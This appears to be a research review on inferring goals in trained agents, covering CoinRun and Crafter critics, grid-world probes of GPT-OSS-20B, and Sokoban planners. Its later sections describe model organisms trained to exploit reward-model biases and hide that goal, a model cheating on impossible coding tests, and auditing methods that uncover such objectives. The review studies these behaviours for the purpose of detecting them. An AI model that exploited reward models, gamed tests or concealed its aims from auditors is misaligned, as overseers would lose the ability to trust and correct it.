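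Langosco and colleagues' agents used shared convolutional layers, so Garcin and colleagues' percentages do not apply to them directly. But the outputs of a shared network can still disagree. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) makes this point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network outputs both a policy and a value. Training encourages each output to be accurate but does not require the two to be consistent, and in practice they often contradict each other. The work proposes choosing moves sometimes with the policy and sometimes with the value estimate during training, so that the network has to align them.

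Errors in the critic can still cause errors in the actor during training. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in a four-room world whose critic began to overestimate the value of states along the left wall at around the 50th round of training. By the 60th round, the actor had learned to avoid the bottom room. A proxy in the critic may therefore explain how the actor's behavior developed, even if the actor ends up with a different proxy.

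### What later work found in critics

Later work on CoinRun supports the finding that the agent had learned little about the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on the game and tested whether asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations would reduce goal misgeneralization. They suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This may not hold for other CoinRun agents, since Langosco and colleagues' agents hit visible coins slightly more often than invisible ones.

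A critic can learn more than this when its training requires it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies the critic of a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health changes. It can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe.

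The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond and made four versions of each, with the diamond, the pickaxe, both, or neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases. If the critic had only associated diamonds with reward, we would not expect it to value that version above the one with only the diamond.

This is compatible with the CoinRun result. Crafter generates a new world for each episode, so the agent can come across diamonds with or without the pickaxe, whereas the coin and the end wall always appeared together in CoinRun's training levels. Naderi and colleagues also took their states from the kind of world the agent had trained in, while Langosco and colleagues tested the critic in situations unlike those in training.

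The Crafter critic had its own shortcut, the agent's inventory. The agent has no memory, so its inventory is a useful sign of which rewards it has already collected. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from early and late in the same episode, leaving everything else unchanged. In 89.1% of 10,000 episodes, the critic gave both the early and the late scene a lower estimate with the late inventory than with the early one.

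As a result, the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. The value is lower because it covers only future reward, and the agent has already received the point for making the pickaxe. The agent makes a pickaxe in practically every episode, so the lower value doesn't mean that it would rather not have one.

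Inferring an agent's goal from its value function can therefore go wrong in two ways. The value estimate may depend on a feature that merely accompanied reward in training, like the wall in CoinRun. Even an accurate estimate predicts only future reward, so it can fall when the agent achieves an outcome it was pursuing.

In some situations, the Crafter critic did fit the agent's behaviour. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas gradually losing health does. The critic's estimate was negative just before about 72% of these deaths. In the other 28%, the critic predicted no loss, so its estimate does not explain every step into lava, though some may have been accidents. When a penalty of 2 points for dying was added, the agent stopped ending its episodes this way.

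Naderi and colleagues argue that testing critics in this way could expose unsafe shortcuts before they consistently affect behaviour. The CoinRun experiments support part of this argument, since a critic can reveal a problem with training without predicting what the agent will do. From such a test, the designers would have found that the agent had probably not learned to seek the coin, but they would also have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

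An inaccurate value estimate may not do even that. *VinePPO* (2024) examined PPO's value network during the training of language models on reasoning tasks. The network often rated bad states as good and vice versa. For most of training, it was also close to chance at identifying the best next step.

### Which part has the goal?

*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) notes that, in practice, developers deploy only the actor. Replacing the critic's output with random numbers after training would not change the behavior of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent. If "the agent's goal" means the goal that explains its actions, it has to describe the actor, and "move right" does that better than "reach the wall".

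This also means that a good critic would not prove that the agent had learned the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues note that the actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value function. Their agent might still have run past the coin even if the critic had responded to the coin wherever it lay.

The critic matters more in an agent that continues to learn, because the critic's errors keep changing the actor. If Langosco and colleagues had continued training in levels with a permeable wall, the critic might at first have taught the agent to stop at the wall. Systems such as AlphaZero also use the value estimate to help choose moves during play.

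Language models may be an intermediate case. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small set of neurons in these models predicts the value of the current state, and give causal evidence that the neurons encode information related to reward. These neurons are part of the network that writes the text, so they would remain if a separate critic were removed after training. But a model could use the predicted value to judge how well it is doing without aiming to increase that value.

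## A language model in a grid world: a goal that can be read but not easily edited

The maze and CoinRun agents learned their goals from reward. A language model can be told its goal, but it may still follow something else, such as a habit from its training data. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it a grid in text form, told it to walk to a goal square in as few steps as possible, and compared its moves with what they could decode from its activations.

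### Moving the goal around the grid

In the prompt, "A" marks the agent, "G" the goal and "#" a wall. The model picks up, down, left or right, and then gets the updated grid. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path. The model always sees the whole grid. The researchers had first tried hiding distant squares, but GPT-OSS-20B and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends. This would have made it hard to tell a poor navigator from an agent with a different goal.

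The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and had one of six wall densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. Each combination of size and density had ten random grids with ten runs on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. A move counted as right if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. Nearly all moves were right in the open rooms, but only 66.6% were right in the mazes without loops. Accuracy also fell with size, from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest.

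Some of these errors might come from a preference for certain places, like the maze agent's preference for the top right. To check, Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows with its columns, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in any measure of behaviour, though the test could have missed a small bias. But an agent that sought a fixed corner would also have failed in the open rooms, where the goal moved around and GPT-OSS-20B made almost no mistakes. The model evidently heads for the goal square, at least when no walls are in the way.

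### A key that opens nothing

Objects that merely look like goals did affect the model. In one kind of maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door on the way to the goal. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were right. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, with a useless key on one of two equally short paths to the goal, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

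A model choosing between the two paths at random would take the one with the key about half the time. With about 100 runs, the sampling error is roughly nine percentage points either way, so the key probably attracted the model. However, the researchers do not report how often it took the same path in their matched grids without a key, and it may have favoured that path anyway. The 75% also lacks a baseline, since some wrong moves would go towards the key's square by accident. The model reached the goal less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

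Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and does not always suppress this association in favour of the task in the prompt. If so, the model already had this proxy before it was given the task, whereas the keys-and-chests agent learned to collect keys through the rewards of its own game.

The prompt may provide a simpler explanation. Its section on keys and doors includes an instruction, marked as important, that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and an example grid that contains both. A model that applied this too broadly might fetch the key because it believed it needed one. It would then have the intended goal but a wrong belief about how to reach it. The researchers could test this by deleting the section, or by replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol and keeping the same instructions. If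 the model still collected keys without the instructions, the association would be the better explanation. Collecting the unfamiliar symbol just as often would instead favor the instructions as the explanation.

### Decoding a map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Each probe received the activations at the last three tokens (units of text) before the model starts to reason, mostly from layer 15, along with the coordinates of one square. It then labeled that square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces what they call a "cognitive map", a term from research on how animals navigate.

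A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, labelled about 70% of squares correctly. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, reached 39% at best. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. As they describe the inputs, the linear probe's score for a label k is

score_k = w_k · h + a_k x + b_k y + c_k

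where h stands for the activations, x and y are the coordinates, and the rest are fixed after training. The activations can raise or lower a label's score only by the same amount at every square. Each label can therefore fill only one unbroken patch of the map, so this probe could not draw scattered walls however simply the model encoded them. When the researchers instead asked probes for the distance to the goal, which needs no map, the linear probe was off by 3.1 to 3.4 steps on average and the non-linear one by 2.7 to 3.2.

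Even the better map marks too many squares as the goal. Arghal and colleagues report on their conference poster that in the largest grids the probe labelled the true goal square as "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares with that label were the goal. The probe must therefore have marked about twelve squares as the goal in a typical grid. One likely reason is that the researchers repeated the rare labels in the training data until they were as common as the others, which encourages a probe to overuse them. The single most probable goal square on each map was correct in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, though on average it was less than two squares from the true goal.

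After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map from its activations fell from 75% to 60% in the grids compared. Accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of an action.

They also decoded sequences of up to ten moves. Using activations from before the model began reasoning, their probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from independent guesses. But paths often continue in one direction, so a probe that could read only the next move and repeated it would also beat independent guessing. The result is good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but weaker evidence that they contain a plan.

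### Scoring the mistakes against the map

A move that is wrong in the real grid might be sensible if the model represents the grid incorrectly. For each step, the researchers took the most probable agent and goal squares from the decoded map, calculated the best moves on that map, and checked whether the model's move was among them.

| Width of grid | Moves right in the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
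|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. By wall density, it ranges from 88.4% in the grids with the fewest walls to 37.4% in the mazes without loops. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the failures comes from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

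Arghal and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may fail: it has the wrong objective, it misunderstands its situation, or it cannot work out the right sequence of actions. They attribute many of the errors to misunderstanding, but that inference holds only if the decoded map shows what the model believed when it moved. If it did, we would expect the model's moves to fit the map better than the real grid, but they fit the map worse at every grid size, 82.5% against 86.9% on average.

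The researchers attribute this to choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal, which discards the probe's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate squares for each, the moves fitted the maps better than they fitted the real grid. But each extra candidate makes more moves count as right, so the fit would probably have improved even if the candidates were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

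In the largest grids, 60.1% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, but 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the map were also right in the real grid. We would expect a similar pattern if the map were just a noisy copy of the grid.

A noisy probe can make a wrong move look right by misplacing the goal or missing a wall. Suppose the goal is directly to the right and the model goes up. If the probe places the goal one square too high, going up is a correct move on the probe's map. Or suppose a wall blocks the direct path and the model walks into the dead end in front of it. If the probe misses the wall, that step is also correct on the map. The model's internal representation need not contain either error. In the largest grids, the probe misplaced the goal 80% of the time and missed about a third of the walls.

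An extreme case shows how large the effect of noise could be. Suppose the map were an open room of m by m squares with the agent and the goal placed at random. They share a row or column with probability 2/(m + 1), and then one of the four directions is right. Otherwise two are right. A given move is therefore right on the map with probability

½ × (1 − 1/(m + 1))

The chance that a random direction is right is 46% in a room 13 squares wide, the space inside the outer walls of the largest grids. In a maze without loops, only one direction is ever right, so the chance is 25%.

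A completely random map would therefore not produce an average of 57.9%, but the probe's errors aren't completely random. Its map usually puts the goal close to the right place and leaves out some of the walls. On such a map, almost any step in the general direction of the goal counts as correct, even one into a dead end in the actual grid. This could push the figure well above 46% even if nothing on the map reflects the model's beliefs. It would also explain why the figure is highest in grids with few walls, where leaving out one wall is often enough to open the direct path.

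For a fairer baseline, the researchers could apply the real errors from one map (displaced squares and missing walls) to another grid of the same size and density, then re-score the moves there. If about 58% of the wrong moves still scored as correct, the figure would reflect the probe and not the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues report no baseline of this kind.

The re-scoring gives some evidence about the goal. A move that is right on a map with the goal in roughly the right place and fewer walls is usually a move towards the goal square. Together with the almost perfect results in open rooms, this suggests that GPT-OSS-20B was trying to reach the goal in these grids and failed because of the walls. The re-scoring doesn't show whether the model misread the walls or read them correctly and failed to plan a way around them. The grid stays in the prompt while the model reasons, so the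 model can check the walls again after the point where the researchers decoded the map. A planning failure is therefore at least as plausible as a false belief.

The map also has no label for a key. The internal evidence therefore comes from grids where the model's goal was hardly in doubt, not from those where its behaviour suggested a second goal.

### Patching one layer and patching all of them

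*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a feature *steerable* if editing its signal in the network changes behaviour the way a real change in the feature would. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to test for this in GPT-OSS-20B.

They made pairs of grids, each 7 squares wide, that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where the two grids had no correct move in common and the model chose a correct move in each. They then copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, either at all the grid tokens, at only the changed squares, or at the tokens just before or just after the reasoning. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

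Replacing the activations at all layers at once changed the move. In 144 control runs where the patch should have made no difference, the move never changed, so patching does not simply disrupt the model.

However, the successful patches do not show where the goal is. According to the main text, patching all layers worked only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. Patching all layers at the grid's tokens is almost the same as putting a different grid in the prompt, and doing so just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. The paper's appendix, however, describes patching all layers as always effective. If the main text is right, even patching all layers had no effect at the tokens before the reasoning, where the researchers had decoded the map, and that would be a further reason to doubt that the model acted on the map.

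A failed edit can also mean that the method doesn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a language model towards different answers and included a planned check that steering could change any answer. It changed none of 400, so the paper draws no conclusion about what the model uses. Arghal and colleagues have better evidence that their method works, since they could change the move by patching every layer. They suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers, so changing one layer is not enough.

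They may also have chosen the wrong layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that probes and steering work best at different layers in models that process text, images and sound. In two of its three models, steering worked best at an earlier stage, when the information was stable but the model could still overwrite it. Three layers are a small sample for ruling out a similar stage in GPT-OSS-20B. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a similar gap in work on medical triage, where probes detected hazards almost perfectly but four kinds of intervention failed to use the information.

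Researchers have edited a more immediate kind of goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave language models multi-part coding tasks and traced the next sub-goal to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When they transplanted the signal for that sub-goal into a different setting, such as another programming language, the model performed the same operation in different code.

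They propose that the model does not need to store the overall goal because it frequently re-reads the task description, compares it with the progress visible in the text, and pursues what remains. If GPT-OSS-20B works this way, it has no lasting internal copy of the goal to overwrite, and researchers would have to change the prompt at every point where the model reads it to change the goal. This would fit both the failed patches and the fading of the map after reasoning, although nobody has tested it in the grid world.

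### Networks that plan in Sokoban

Editing has worked much better in networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are small and recurrent, meaning they carry information from one step to the next, and their activations form grids that line up with the board.

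Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Together, their predictions usually form connected routes from the boxes to the targets, and the routes improve when the agent has extra time before it moves.

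To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. In the walking levels, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. In the pushing levels, the intervention succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

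Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read such a plan without probes. In their network, particular channels stand for particular directions, and high activation at a square means a box there will go that way. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with probes. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar problem with a probe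 for truthfulness in a language model.

The difference between the Sokoban networks and GPT-OSS-20B may come from the networks or from the methods. The Sokoban networks have about 1.3 million parameters, learned a single game, and represent each part of the plan at the matching board position. A linear probe also gives a direction to add at a chosen square. The non-linear probe in the grid-world study gives no such direction, and the researchers swapped whole sets of activations. Language models can also develop map-like representations. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, developed a robust one after training on random walks through grids, and the researchers examined it with causal interventions.

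### A plan is not yet a goal

Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The edits therefore changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but it still pursued the targets.

Attempts to edit something closer to a goal mostly failed. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained one probe to read where each box would move and another to read which target the agent would fill next. Edits with the box probe had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases on average, and edits with the target probe in 4.6%. When the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards a bad plan, it usually worked out a better one. We would expect this if the network's aim of solving the level had survived the edits. The researchers also looked for a signal of how good each plan is but did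 not find one.

The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues presents the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and treats the strength of a path's activations as something like a value estimate. This estimate differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points per step, because the activations do not reflect the length of a path. Short paths usually win because they link box and target sooner. The researchers used this to set up a case in which the agent took the longer of two paths. The internal evidence predicted this behaviour, which ordinary levels would not have revealed because the quickest path to form there is generally also the shortest.

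Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say in the slides for their talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, that their research objective is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Their results mostly address the first question. None of these studies ran a decorrelation test, and a plan to push a box to a certain square looks the same whatever made the network target that square.

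One of the 2024 experiments suggests how to tell a wrong goal from poor planning. In some levels, putting the first box on a target too early makes the level impossible to finish. The agent often made this mistake, which could mean that it valued the immediate point for a box on a target more than the larger reward for finishing. But when the researchers gave it six extra steps to compute before its first move, it stopped making it. An agent that wanted only the immediate point would have had no reason to delay placing the box, so the error probably came from too little planning.

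The same test could be run on GPT-OSS-20B by letting it reason longer and checking whether its wrong moves disappear. Arghal and colleagues kept its reasoning effort on "low" because at higher settings it did not finish reasoning about the large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. The test would therefore have to start with the smaller grids and the useless key.

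## A model with a planted goal: checking the methods against a known answer

In the mazes, CoinRun and the text grid world, researchers inferred the agent's goal but had no way to check their answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a goal they had chosen and to hide it, then asked teams who knew nothing about the training to find the goal. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

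### Planting the goal and hiding it

The planted goal concerns how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model*, a network that scores responses roughly as people would. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them, which is one reason chatbots flatter their users. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that does this as a general aim, giving reward models whatever they score highly even when users would not want it.

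They made up 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with at least one decimal place, and medical answers that do not send the user to a doctor. They trained a model from Anthropic's Claude Haiku series in three stages:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents that described the 52 biases as if they were research findings.
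2. They trained it to exploit most of the biases, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. They held out five biases, which the model had read about but never earned a reward for exploiting.
3. They trained it to hide the goal when questioned.

The third stage fits the planted goal. One of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in RLHF may have shaped the model's behaviour, so a model that aims for high scores has a reason not to admit this.

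Later work mostly uses a public copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made it from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and described it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They kept the documents but replaced the second stage with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They sampled six responses to each prompt, scored each by how many of the applicable biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring.

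Before the third stage, when a user asked the copy why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it cited the biases of reward models. After that stage, it replied that it found the format helpful. In 100 automated interrogations, the rate at which it mentioned the biases fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator had a list of them.

### A list of habits or one goal?

A model could do well in the second stage by learning separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and decimals to numbers. It could also learn to do whatever reward models score highly. Both would earn the same reward on the trained biases, so Marks and colleagues used the held-out biases as a decorrelation test. One held-out bias is that reward models give higher scores to Spanish responses containing a colour word. The second stage did not reward colour words in Spanish, so we wouldn't expect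 a model with only the trained habits to add them.

Marks and colleagues found that their model exploited biases for which it had never received reward, and the copy did so too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of five trained and five held-out biases. DPO raised the rate of exploitation on both groups compared with the model that had only read the documents. This comparison matters because reading many documents about colour words in Spanish could by itself make a model write more of them.

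The result depended on the training method. When the researchers replaced DPO with imitation of the high-scoring responses, the model exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that their filter missed some responses that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and that imitating these taught the model not to exploit it.

The held-out biases count against a list of habits, but other goals also predict that the model will exploit them. The replication included another test for these. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician, and then asked about a different article. The candidate goals predict different results:

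| What the model learned | Held-out bias from the documents | New preference of a reward model | New preference of a mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained habits | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Follow every preference in the documents | Follows it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Please any judge it hears of | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it |
| Please reward models | Follows it | Follows it | Ignores it |

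For the Haiku model, the gap between the last two columns grew by 11 percentage points over training, which is evidence for "please reward models". For the copy, the gap grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The copy may therefore have learned to follow the preferences in its documents without learning the broader goal of pleasing reward models.

So the "known answer" is less certain than it sounds. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but they have to infer from its behaviour what it learned, as Langosco and colleagues did with the mouse.

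### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave the Haiku model to four teams who didn't know its goal or how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of patterns, called *features*, using only a few of them at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

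The audit shows that people can find a planted goal, but two of the methods had unusual help. The training data contained documents that described the biases in plain words, so a team that found them had nearly found the answer. If a model becomes reward-seeking through ordinary training, there may be no such documents to find. The sparse autoencoder had also been trained on the synthetic documents. The comparison between teams is weak evidence about how much access to the weights and data helps, because only one team lacked that access.

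Two of the techniques that Marks and colleagues tested rely on the model having been trained to keep its secret only when it writes as an assistant. In *user persona sampling*, an auditor has the model write the user's next message. In *third-person sampling*, the model continues a text about "the assistant". These techniques revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Even the lower rate is useful, since 100 independent samples would contain at least one revealing text about 70% of the time. But on the public copy, both techniques almost always failed after the third stage. A method can therefore succeed on one version of a planted model and fail on another with the same intended goal.

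Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked its features by total activation at the start of the copy's responses and examined the top 20. One feature was active when the copy quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the network represents these very different habits as related, as we would expect if one goal lay behind them.

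In the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor reading its usual label would not have connected it to reward models. The researchers knew what they were looking for and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. They also did not report editing the feature to see whether the model stopped exploiting the biases.

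In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could take over such investigations. The agents uncovered a planted goal, and unlike human teams, they can repeat an audit without remembering the answer.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspicious training can ask what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this using only the two models' outputs. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. For a token v after the text x, the method computes

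Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the earlier model

It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts and compute the differences at the first 30 positions of each.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
3. Rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

A vocabulary has at least 100,000 tokens, so a token picked at random would appear in about 0.1% of the lists or fewer. Kocher and colleagues compared the public copy with the original Llama model and found many tokens linked to the biases:

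| Reference text | Token | Share of positions | Related bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "AI" | 60.6% | The common theme of all the biases |
| Web pages | "Kotlin" | 14.9% | A rule about code in the Kotlin programming language |
| Web pages | "chocolate" | 12.5% | Chocolate in recipes |
| Multilingual text | "color" | 16.8% | Colour words in Spanish (held out) |
| School maths problems | "odds" | 14.5% | Probabilities written as odds |

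Kocher and colleagues connected the tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases, but they already had the list of biases when they did so. An auditor without it would have seen "chocolate" next to digits and words such as "for" and "with", which were almost as common. The AI theme among the top tokens would help, but Kocher and colleagues did not run a blind audit of this model. They recommend the method as a first step that gives auditors something to investigate.

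The Spanish example also shows a limit of the comparison. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had filtered the held-out biases out of the second stage, so the colour words probably come from the documents. A model that had read the same documents and then learned to *avoid* pleasing reward models might produce similar tokens. The comparison shows what the training was about, but an auditor would still need to test what the model does with it, for instance by asking for recipes where chocolate doesn't belong. In the maze network, too, representing the cheese's location was different from seeking it.

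Researchers can also use checkpoints from several stages of training to study when a change occurred. The forum post *When are concealment features learned* tracks four sparse-autoencoder features linked to concealment through the copy's three stages. One of them is absent from the original Llama model, so later training presumably created it.

Often no suitable earlier version is available. Outside auditors of a commercial model usually cannot get its earlier checkpoints, and Diff Mining also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Even a developer with every checkpoint may learn little if the goal arose early, because the comparison cannot reveal a goal that both versions share. If the earlier version is too old, the comparison also picks up every other change. For a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the top tokens were words like "Hmm" and "Maybe".

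### Auditing without the earlier model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools that examine only the finished model. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

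With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. With one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 after features about regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. Other tools, including one that only used prompts, did even better on this model.

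The agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This failure may partly explain why the human teams got more from a sparse autoencoder than this agent did, though their autoencoder had also been trained on the planted documents.

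The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. The Haiku model and its public copy also learned about their biases from documents, so the original audit may have been an easier case.

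### Are planted goals too easy to find?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own models. The evidence comes mainly from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). They studied 33 models trained on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking. They trained 20 of these and took the other 13 from other researchers. For each, they ran the model and its earlier version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at the first five tokens. They then translated this average difference into tokens, or added it to the trained model's activations while it wrote.

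The difference revealed what the models had been trained on. One model had been trained on false facts about cakes. When the researchers steered it with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes. An AI agent that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

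The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a topic, so the network learns a constant push towards that topic, even in unrelated text. The frequent "AI" token in the comparison of the public copy looks like a trace of this push. Ordinary training uses varied data, so the goals it produces may leave no constant push. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training, the traces mostly disappeared, although some models then learned the planted behaviour less well.

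In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is the same. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A tool's success at finding a quirk should then depend mainly on how the network stores it.

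The four tools, which read activations or steered with them, gave very different results for models with nearly the same behaviour. Few patterns held across quirks, tools and model types. Building the quirk into the data of an existing training stage, which is closer to how a quirk might arise naturally, often produced models that were harder to interpret. Models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's responses were usually much harder still.

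Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a planted model should show its behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce text and activations that look natural. They found that many planted models do not. They tested 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates activations directly into tokens. It recovered the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to chat (0.61).

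This complicates the objection, because unrealistic training may also make a goal harder to find. The direction of the link varied in the researchers' own models, which had learned demographic biases in medical questions. Models with better chat ability showed less evidence of a gender bias, while models with better medical accuracy showed more evidence of a racial bias. Wang and colleagues describe these links as correlations and do not claim that realism causes either one.

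They recommend DPO over plain imitation, and then moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

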